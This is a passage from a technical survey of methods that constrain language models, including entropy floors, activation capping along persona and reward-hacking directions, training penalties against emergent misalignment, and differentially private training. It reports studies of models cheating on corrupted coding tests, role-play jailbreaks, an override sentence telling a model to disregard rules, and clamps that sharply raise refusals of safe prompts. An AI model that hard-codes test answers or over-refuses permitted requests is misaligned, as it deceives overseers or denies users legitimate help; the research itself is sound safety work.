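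Two of the papers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on the same six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Method | Kang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | – | 45.5 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | – | 47.8 |
| Clip-higher | – | 49.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 44.1 | 50.7 |
| KL-Cov | 46.6 | 50.5 |
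| The paper's own method | 50.2 | 52.4 |

Clip-Cov's score differs by 6.6 points between the papers, which is more than either new method gained over GRPO with one update per batch. The papers used different response lengths and sampling settings, and Xu and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on the test benchmarks. GRPO with one update per batch reached 50.1% while its entropy collapsed, so low entropy can't be the only thing limiting scores.

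The case for controlling entropy is stronger in long runs. Li and colleagues report that after 400,000 training samples, GRPO scored 9.4% on the AIME 2025 competition and Entrocraft scored 16.2%. GRPO had stopped improving after the first 100,000 samples. A constant entropy target did not work for that long, because the model eventually made few mistakes and the steps that raised entropy had only those few bad responses to learn from. Entropy then swung widely and performance dropped. The best schedule lowered the target steadily from about 0.6 to about 0.1 nats.

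### Variety that does not matter

These papers measure a language model's entropy as an average over tokens, so a policy can raise it wherever doing so reduces reward least. Suppose a coding model must average at least 0.1 nats per token over a 100-token program, or 10 nats in total. Fifteen even choices between two variable names supply 10.4 nats, so the model can meet the floor and still write the same cheat every time.

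The clearest evidence that policies shift entropy from some decisions to others comes from robots. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine's agent started near costly regions. Its policy had low entropy there and much higher entropy in the second half of the episode, where random movement was harmless. This is good behaviour, but it shows that average entropy is a poor guide to the entropy of any particular decision.

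For language models, the evidence is indirect. When Xu and colleagues trained with a plain bonus, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and responses became much longer. They also measured pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts, which should rise if the extra variety includes new approaches. On AIME 2024, pass@32 was 50.1% with the bonus and 59.8% with plain GRPO, even though the bonus raised the average score on single attempts. These figures must be noisy, because the bonus-trained model's reported score fell from 46.9% at 8 attempts to 43.9% at 16, and extra attempts can't reduce the number of problems solved.

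More entropy can also come with more useful variety. ERA and OPEFO both raised pass@k scores above GRPO's. But none of these results separates variation in wording from variation in method. ERA's focus on the highest-entropy tokens doesn't separate them either, since a free choice between synonyms also has high entropy.

### States with one safe action

A floor that applies in every state avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because it can force the agent to take unsafe actions. Suppose nine of an agent's ten actions are unsafe in some state. A floor of 0.5 nats makes the agent take an unsafe action at least 9% of the time, so over ten such states the probability of at least one unsafe action is at least 61%. Punishing unsafe actions more heavily during training would lower this rate if the agent had an entropy bonus instead of a floor, but no policy that meets the floor can go below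 9%.

The floor can also conflict with a limit on distance from a trusted model. If the trusted model takes unsafe actions 0.1% of the time in that state, any policy that meets the floor has a KL divergence of at least 0.32 nats from the trusted model. No policy could then satisfy both a KL cap of 0.1 nats and an entropy floor of 0.5 nats.

A floor on average entropy, like SAC's target, lets the policy be deterministic in dangerous states as long as there are enough harmless states where it can vary its actions. If there aren't, SAC keeps raising the temperature, which makes the policy more random in the dangerous states too. Always taking the most likely action after training removes the errors that the floor forces, but also the variety it was meant to protect.

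A designer who knows which actions are safe could apply the entropy floor to those alone, but the safety would then come from the list of safe actions, not from the floor. AEnt similarly limits its entropy bonus to some of the tokens, but it selects those that are already most likely under the model. If one of them is unsafe and less likely than the others, the bonus still rewards making it more probable.

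## Clamping activations while a model runs

Activation clamping applies to a finished model, unlike most of the limits described so far, which apply while a policy trains. It edits the model's internal vectors as the model generates each token and leaves the parameters unchanged, so an operator can switch it on or off at any time.

### Finding a direction and limiting it

To find the direction for a trait, researchers usually collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, record the activations at one layer, average each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) when a model flatters the user and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length of 5 gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). This method picks up everything that differs between the two sets, so if the flattering responses are also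 longer, the direction partly measures length.

Let h be an activation, p its projection along v, and τ the limit. The two clamps are

cap: h ← h − max(0, p − τ) × v

floor: h ← h + max(0, τ − p) × v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the cap is 2. The activation h = (5, 0) has a projection of 3 onto v, so the cap subtracts 1 × v and leaves (4.4, −0.8), which has a projection of exactly 2. An activation whose projection is already below 2 does not change. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same multiple of v to every activation.

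The cap holds exactly for the projection at that layer and token, whatever the prompt. It fixes nothing else. At right angles to v, the example vector extends by 4 both before and after the edit, and later layers may be able to detect the trait there. They can also restore the projection itself. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so if the next layer's output has a projection of 2, the total rises to 4, which is higher than before the cap. (A cap on the logits, the final scores that determine the token probabilities, avoids this because no layers follow it.)

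Later layers seem to push edited activations back toward those the model normally produces. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by shuffling coordinates among real ones, then inserted them partway through several open models. Real activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones tended to shrink at first, then grow at close to the normal rate after more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this pattern as error correction.

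A large enough edit can still change the output. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations for refusals and compliant answers fall in two separate regions along a refusal direction. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

The choice of layer may also matter. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found clearer cases of Llama-3.3-70B resisting steering when it was applied at layer 33 than at layer 50. The paper suggests that an earlier edit leaves the model more layers in which to correct it.

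### Clamping features in Claude

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found directions without choosing the traits in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many features matched recognizable topics, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code.

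Templeton and colleagues tested what a feature did by fixing its value while the model ran, so the cap and the floor were the same number. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Setting the code-error feature to three times its maximum made the model output a false error message for a correct program. When they set the same feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the output of a buggy program as if the bug had been fixed. Clamping could also bypass the model's safeguards.

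Unlike these examples, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured what else a clamp changes. It tested 29 features related to social bias and politics, adding a multiple of each feature's direction to the activations. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test held up for steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range.

Even inside the range, the effects were hard to predict. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. An anti-abortion feature shifted answers about immigration by about 22%, while a feature for immigration shifted them by only 4%. But two features for neutrality and balance reduced bias in all nine categories tested, with little loss of accuracy. Anthropic concluded that anyone deploying a steered model would have to evaluate it carefully first.

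O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried clamping as a safety measure in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked at which features were active when Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, refused to write instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, then tested them and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. The table compares two clamp values with a prompt telling the model to consider safety.

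| | No change | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores on knowledge and mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the features behind refusal are entangled with general abilities. The safety prompt was weaker against single unsafe requests, but it stopped slightly more of the multi-turn attacks and barely changed the benchmark scores. It also made the model refuse more safe prompts. The increase was smaller than with either clamp on the safe prompts in the table, but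 larger on a second set, where refusals rose from 22% to 55%.

Clamping a feature may also be a poor way to steer. *AxBench* (2025) found that it worked worse on average than adding the feature's direction, although the results were much better on a model with 9 billion parameters than on one with 2 billion. Replacing the fixed value with a floor made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because any one feature is inactive on most tokens, where a floor and a fixed value have the same effect.

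*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that easily computed statistics of a feature can predict its side effects before anyone steers with it. But the best predictor differs between models, so developers would have to identify it again for each one.

### The Assistant Axis

Holding a feature at a fixed value changes the activations at almost every token, including those where nothing was wrong. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) proposed a limit that acts only when an activation leaves its usual range. They call the method activation capping, but the version they tested sets a minimum, which keeps a model from drifting too far from its normal character as a helpful assistant.

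To find the direction, Lu and colleagues asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a jester. Each model answered 240 questions under five instructions for each character, which gave 1,200 responses per character. A language model judged whether each response stayed in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did to get one vector per character. They also averaged the activations over responses the models gave as themselves. At each layer, the Assistant Axis is this average minus the mean of the vectors for fully played characters.

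This direction closely resembles the main way the characters differ. Consultants and reviewers are near the Assistant end, and ghosts and bards are near the other.

The models also drifted along the axis without being told to play a role. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

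Position on the axis predicts harmful answers only roughly. When Qwen played a character in one turn and received a harmful request in the next, its position in the first turn correlated moderately with harmful answers in the second (0.39 to 0.52). Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful. But the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

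Lu and colleagues set the floor by comparing the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses, some in character and some not. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability, and is also close to the average projection of the model's ordinary responses. That average is surprisingly low, since the model's ordinary character is at one end of the axis. A floor at this level probably changes many activations in ordinary conversations, not just unusual ones.

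Lu and colleagues report that they had to apply the floor at several layers at once to get a useful effect, as one would expect if later layers can undo the edit. The best settings applied it to every token at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71).

They tested these settings on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and an instruction to play a character likely to answer it. The floor reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. Scores on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and a few rose slightly.

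A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful responses. Without a floor, these prompts succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work with the floor. The same questions without the role-playing instruction produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using results from these same tests, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

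They then replayed a few long conversations with the floor, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, Qwen had originally encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With the floor, it hedged and suggested healthier behaviour. In another, Llama recognized with the floor that a simulated user was in serious distress, which it had originally missed.

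Lu and colleagues list several limits:

- None of the models was a frontier model, and none used step-by-step reasoning, which they switched off in Qwen.
- Another language model played most of the users.
- The assumption that a single straight direction captures the Assistant is "likely flawed", and some of the character may be in the model's parameters without appearing in its activations.

The test also favoured the method because every prompt worked by changing the model's character. An attack that leaves the model sounding like a helpful assistant might never bring the projection below the floor.

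### Capping a reward-hacking direction

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a model that cheats on programming tasks. The study used Qwen3.5-27B and a benchmark with deliberately corrupted tests, which a program can pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The honest course is to submit a program that follows the instructions and fails the tests.

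Another language model labelled sentences in the model's transcripts as hacking or as declining to hack. Meek and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of sentence and subtracted the declining direction from the hacking one, so a high projection onto the result indicates hacking. This calculation used only 24 transcripts. They applied the cap only at layer 35, to every token of the model's reasoning.

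They also tried three alternatives. The first was a written specification in the prompt that prohibited hacking. The second was a floor on activations along a direction associated with referring to that specification. For the third, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made the model more likely to write sentences such as "I should not cheat here", then added it to every activation.

The table gives results from 60 attempts per method, two on each of 30 tasks. The last column covers the original, solvable versions of the tasks.

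| Method | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Specification in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Floor for the specification, at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Optimized vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

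Lower caps change more activations, and hacking fell steadily as the cap came down. The fall from 27% is clear, but the best methods are hard to tell apart because their rates of 3%, 2% and 0% correspond to two hacks, one hack and no hacks.

Part of the effect may come from the model becoming more inclined to finish and submit its work, rather than from honesty. Meek and colleagues point out that pushing away from hacking along their direction also has this effect, because sentences that decline to hack often come just before the model submits.

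The written specification did about as well as the cap, but they argue that a cap is still useful because a user can override a prompt. When they added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that it should disregard any rule that got in the way, most of the specification's benefit disappeared. They did not test the capped model with the same sentence, so it is unknown whether a cap would hold up better.

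Meek and colleagues then tested the method beyond programming, on 400 written questions that also invite reward hacking. The projections had a different distribution, so they used 91 of the questions to choose new thresholds and tested on the other 309. The model hacked 42% of these without intervention. A cap using the vector optimized on programming tasks reduced this to 34%. With a vector optimized again for the new questions, a cap at −15 reduced it to 23%, and a cap at −25 reduced it to 18% but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 8%. Adding a newly optimized vector worked better, reducing hacking to 12% with 6% of answers degenerate, or to 6% with 11% degenerate.

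### Thresholds in other languages

Changing the language also moves activations relative to a threshold. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt the Assistant Axis in 31 languages, using Qwen3-32B and a smaller set of 30 characters and 50 questions.

They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the gap. Raising an activation by 1 along the English axis therefore raises it by only 0.378 along the Swahili axis.

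The floor transferred even less well than the direction. Yoo and colleagues projected the model's ordinary responses in each language onto the English axis, at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had used. Averaged over those layers, only English was above the English floor, so the floor would edit the model's normal state in all 30 other languages. Languages with less text on the web were generally further below the floor and would be changed the most.

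Yoo and colleagues did not run the model with the floor, so the floor's effect on answers in these languages is unknown. It might reduce harm, make ordinary answers worse, or both.

They did test steering by addition in nine languages, against a well-known prompt that tells the model to play an amoral character. Steering toward the Assistant reduced clearly harmful assistance from 51% to 23%. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis gave a harmful rate only about 2 percentage points higher than steering along the English axis. The English direction is therefore useful in other languages, but a floor also requires a threshold, which would probably have to be set separately for each language. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no human checked the translations, which may account for some of the differences.

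### From tested prompts to deployment

In these experiments, harmful behaviour became less frequent on the prompts tested. However, seeing no hacks in 60 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% on similar tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts without a hack, at about three hours each. Even that result would apply only to similar tasks, because no theorem connects the projection at layer 35 to what the model does.

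Unlike best-of-n sampling, an activation clamp also does not limit how much more likely other behaviours can become. O'Brien and colleagues tested how often their model refused safe prompts and found that the clamp made these refusals 11 times as common. A clamp could also make a rare harmful response much more common on prompts that nobody has tested.

None of the models in these experiments had been trained with the clamp in place. Training under such a limit is a separate problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used a training penalty modelled on activation capping.

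No developer seems to have said publicly that it uses activation caps in a product. Lu and colleagues describe putting them into production as an open challenge, and Anthropic's summary of their work, *assistant axis*, offers only a research demo. The demo, *Assistant Axis* by Lu (2026), lets visitors chat with Llama 3.3 70B with and without the cap. Monitoring activations is further along than editing them. According to Meek and colleagues, production systems already use simple classifiers on activations to detect misuse such as cybercrime.

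## Constraining activations during training

Capping activations during training carries a greater risk of rerouting than capping them at run time, because the weights are still changing and can adjust around the cap.

Suppose a model can fit its training data through two internal quantities, a and b, and b has only a tenth of a's effect. A penalty discourages a, so training minimizes

(1 − a − 0.1b)² + λa²

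For any λ above zero, the minimum is at a = 0 and b = 10, where both terms are zero. The model can therefore fit the data however large λ is, even if a is fixed at zero. The penalty only slows training. Gradient descent moves b a tenth as fast as a, and each unit of b has a tenth of the effect, so with a held at zero, the fit takes about a hundred times as long, and a short training run would wrongly suggest that the penalty prevents it.

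### Emergent misalignment and the choice of features

The best test of this problem uses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that such models praise dictators and recommend crimes, and that the effect largely disappears when the training data present the same code as material for a security course. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites one explanation from other work, that general misalignment takes smaller weight changes than misalignment on a single topic.

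Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalizing the features that cause it. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared this model with the original at layer 20 of 32, using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features, and chose 20 features in three stages:

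1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment, and kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
2. They pushed each feature in the original model the way fine-tuning had moved it, to see whether this caused misalignment. They also pushed it the opposite way in the misaligned model, to see whether this repaired it. Up to 40 features from each group went through.
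3. They varied the strength of the push for each remaining feature, up to the point where 10% of answers became incoherent. The final 20 features could both cause and repair misalignment, and ranked highest for repair.

The tests of cause and repair were necessary. Penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly.

### A one-sided penalty

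Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these features. Let z be a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For each token of the training answers, the penalty is

Σ max(0, z − z₀)² over features that misalignment raises
+ Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² over features that misalignment lowers

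Training minimizes the usual loss plus λ times the average of this penalty. If a feature in the first group has an activation of 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the new one, it adds 0.25 to the penalty. If its activation instead falls to 0.5, it adds nothing. The original activation is therefore a soft cap for features in the first group and a soft floor for those in the other.

On 29 other prompts, 40% of the models' answers were misaligned with no penalty. This fell to 21% with λ at 1,000, with almost no additional incoherence, and to 2.8% with λ at 100,000, where 12% of answers were incoherent. The result was better when layers 21 to 32 were frozen during training. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, which is a success here because the aim was for it to learn that narrow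 task without becoming broadly misaligned.

The 20 features from finance also worked when the training data came from six other domains, such as health and legal advice. With λ at 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4%.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, steering at run time, preventative steering, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a default. Averaged over the six domains, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of these alternatives for the same task performance. All these results come from a single pass through the training data.

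### Misalignment returns

With more passes, misalignment gradually came back, even under strong penalties. After two passes with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty itself stayed near zero throughout, so a developer watching only the penalized quantity would have missed the misalignment.

The first of three explanations the paper considers is that the features changed their meaning, so the penalty no longer acted on what it was meant to. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer-20 activations accurately. This is fairly weak evidence against the explanation, since accurate reconstruction does not show that each feature still has the same effect on behaviour.

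The second explanation is that the later layers, which the penalty does not reach, learned to produce misalignment by themselves. Two experiments count against it:

- Misalignment also returned when layers 21 to 32 were frozen, so changes to those layers are not necessary.
- In the model whose misalignment had returned, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activation of each generated token with the original model's activation for the same text. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers kept their trained weights, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20.

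That leaves the third explanation, that training found other directions at layer 20. Repeating the three-stage search on this model turned up 20 new features that could also cause and repair misalignment. A feature's score is the misalignment it causes in one model plus the misalignment it removes in the other. The new features averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20, so they are weaker, as in the example with a and b, but still usable.

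Ustaomeroglu and Qu then penalized a combined set of 100 features, and misalignment stayed consistently lower over repeated passes. Some of this improvement may come from the size of the set, because they compared it with the original 20 features rather than with 100 features from the first search. In their other experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more but tended to hurt performance on the training task. The result doesn't show whether another search would find yet more routes.

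The original features might also have become active again on other prompts despite the near-zero penalty, because training computes the penalty only on the financial answers. Measuring the features on the 29 test prompts would show whether they did.

Runjin Chen and colleagues reported a case similar to BLOCK-EM in 2025. According to Nadaf, they found that when they penalized the direction for a trait during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

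Stopping training early can help. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models generally mastered the training task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model was already at 40% after one pass without the penalty. A developer who offers fine-tuning to customers also may not control how long they train.

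### Spare routes in a finished network

When researchers remove a component from a trained network, later components often make up for part of what it contributed, even without further training. Researchers call this self-repair.

An early example of self-repair comes from GPT-2 Small, a small language model in which certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) copy the correct name into a sentence. When three of these heads are removed, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the self-repair to two later heads. These two heads normally make the word the model is about to predict less likely, and they do so less strongly when the signal for that word is weaker. Self-repair is usually incomplete. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that in Pythia-1B, another small model, removing a head still causes a small but noticeable change in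 the output even when the model compensates for the loss.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair with a toy model that works like a switch: the backup contributes nothing while the main component is intact, and takes over fully when it is gone. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found a straight line instead. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues set the signal s in these neurons to different levels, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later components supported the correct answer. For most of them,

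support = constant + γ × s

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and the slope was negative for 52 of those. A component with a negative slope pushes the output more toward the correct answer, or less away from it, as the main signal weakens. Many of these components pushed the output away from the correct answer in the normal model. Removing the main signal reduced this effect, and reversing the signal far enough made them push toward the answer.

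On this account, the compensation is a fixed property of the weights, not a special response to the deletion. These tasks are also much simpler than misalignment, but they show that deleting a signal can change what other components contribute even when no weight changes. If training penalizes one signal, strengthening existing connections may be enough to compensate for it.

### Removing a direction during training

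Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) uses a clamp instead of a penalty. It sets the projection of activations along chosen directions to zero throughout fine-tuning, so the model can't reduce its training loss by using those directions. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold on Mistral-Small-24B. The models were tested without the clamp, so the benefit lasted after its removal.

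The closest thing to a test under longer training is Nadaf's experiment with a similar method on Qwen2.5-14B. He found a small set of directions by giving the original model the same text under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and comparing the activations. Removing these directions at three layers during fine-tuning on harmful advice had the following effect:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Directions removed |
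|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment, one pass | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Broad misalignment, two passes | 25.3% | 0.024% |
| Harmful advice on the training topic, one pass | 90% | 0% |

Removing random directions instead left broad misalignment at 27.5%. Removing the chosen directions from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only 36%, so most of the benefit depends on clamping during training.

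Misalignment did not return in the second pass, unlike with BLOCK-EM. But the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the clamp may have worked by preventing it from learning harmful advice at all. Nadaf acknowledges that he cannot tell whether this is the reason. Two passes on one model are also weak evidence of what would happen after ten.

He also tried blocking weight updates along the same directions while leaving the activations alone. Misalignment was essentially unchanged, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% for the unblocked run. Weight changes along other directions were evidently enough to produce the behaviour.

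### Supplying the direction instead

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds the direction for a bad trait to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the training data are easiest to fit when the projection along this direction is 3. If steering adds all 3, the weights can contribute nothing, and the projection returns to 0 when steering stops. If steering instead subtracts 2, the weights must contribute 5, and the projection stays at 5 when steering stops.

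Drake and Eberstadt observed this second effect. Steering away from a misalignment direction while training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Steering along random directions did not raise misalignment.

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering and several other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using four sets of harmful training data. The table shows their results averaged over the four sets. A high figure in the last column means the model still learned its narrow task.

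| Method | Broad misalignment | Harmful answers on the training topic |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% |
| Penalty on distance between activations | 18.8% | 36.0% |
| Adding selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering reduced broad misalignment the most but interfered with the narrow task on three of the four datasets. The penalty on distance between activations covered every fifth layer but had almost no effect at the strength they chose, so covering more of the network isn't enough by itself. Mixing in harmless examples, equal to 5% of the training data, kept misalignment almost as low as steering did without interfering with the narrow task. They selected examples to which a misaligned model assigns much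 lower probability than an aligned model does.

Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. On school mathematics, ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. When training included steering toward an "evil" direction, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at higher strength. This is probably because the model writes its own training answers in reinforcement learning, so steering changes the data as well as the updates.

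Preventative steering can also have side effects that capability tests miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate or flatter the user. At the highest steering strength, at least 70% of the hallucination trait remained in every model. The same steering affected refusals much more, and on Qwen2.5-7B the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 72% to 4%. That change is welcome, but steering against flattery raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 8% to 12%. General knowledge and coherence changed little, so testing them would not have revealed these shifts.

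Misalignment can also return when the prompt changes, even with no further training. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculation prompting reduced misaligned answers from 11% to 2% without a system prompt, but some system prompts raised them to 13%.

Kaczér and colleagues and Tang and colleagues varied the strength of preventative steering but not the length of training, so their results do not show whether the protection from steering would last longer than BLOCK-EM's. The example with a projection of 3 suggests that it might, because steering removes the pressure to learn the trait, while a penalty leaves that pressure in place and blocks one way of responding to it. But the steering has to match the change that training on the data would otherwise cause, and Tang and colleagues' results show that steering along a single direction can fall well short of that.

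## Internal bounds that come with proofs

In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned through features that the penalty did not cover. Differentially private training avoids such rerouting because it clamps the only channel through which a training example can affect the model. Similar proofs bound how far a network's outputs can move when its inputs change and how much a hardware fault can corrupt a stored number.

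### Differentially private training

Language models sometimes repeat their training data word for word, including private details. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one example. Each step works as follows:

1. The code picks a random batch, including each example with a small fixed probability.
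2. It computes a separate gradient for each example, and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC in every direction.
4. It divides the total by the expected batch size and uses the result to update the weights.

Ordinary training code clips only the average gradient, so one example with a very large gradient can set the direction of the whole update. If the code instead clips each example's gradient to norm C before summing, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C.

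Clipping alone does not make training private, because someone who knew all the other examples could still work out what the last one contributed. The noise hides that contribution. Suppose C is 1, σ is 4, and the clipped gradients along some direction add up to 10 without Alice's record and 11 with it. A noisy total of 10.5 is equally likely either way. Even a total of 18.5, which is more than two standard deviations above 10, is only 1.65 times as likely with her record as without it. Changing C does not affect this ratio, because it scales the largest possible contribution and the noise equally.

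Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, second dataset) + δ

This resembles a density-ratio cap whose reference is a model trained without the example. The small allowance δ covers rare results where the ratio is larger.

Every step reveals a little more, so the proof has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues prove that the noise is sufficient if

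σ ≥ c × q × √(T × ln(1/δ)) / ε

where q is the probability that an example is in a given batch, T is the number of steps and c is a constant. The theorem applies when ε is below a constant times q²T. With q at 1%, σ at 4, 10,000 steps and δ at 0.00001, their method of adding up the loss gives an ε of about 1.26, and the best earlier method gave 9.34. The factor e^ε falls from about 11,400 to 3.5 with no change to the training itself.

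The guarantee holds whatever is done to the model afterwards. The inequality applies to every set of models, including the set of all models that would recite Alice's phone number after some particular fine-tuning and prompt. No later step can therefore reveal more about her record than the inequality allows, unless that step uses the record again. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training method, can read the model's weights, and controls all the other training examples.

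The proof fails if an example can influence the model other than through its own clipped gradient. Batch normalization, for instance, rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, so one example can change the gradients of the others before clipping.

### The cost to language models

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained entirely with this method. At its release, it was the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The tokenizer was not private, so the guarantee does not cover anything it might reveal.

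Since e² is about 7.4, if a model would produce a secret one time in a billion without having seen it, training on the secret can raise that rate to at most about 7.5 times in a billion. Google also tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking the next 50. Google detected no memorization, while every non-private Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text.

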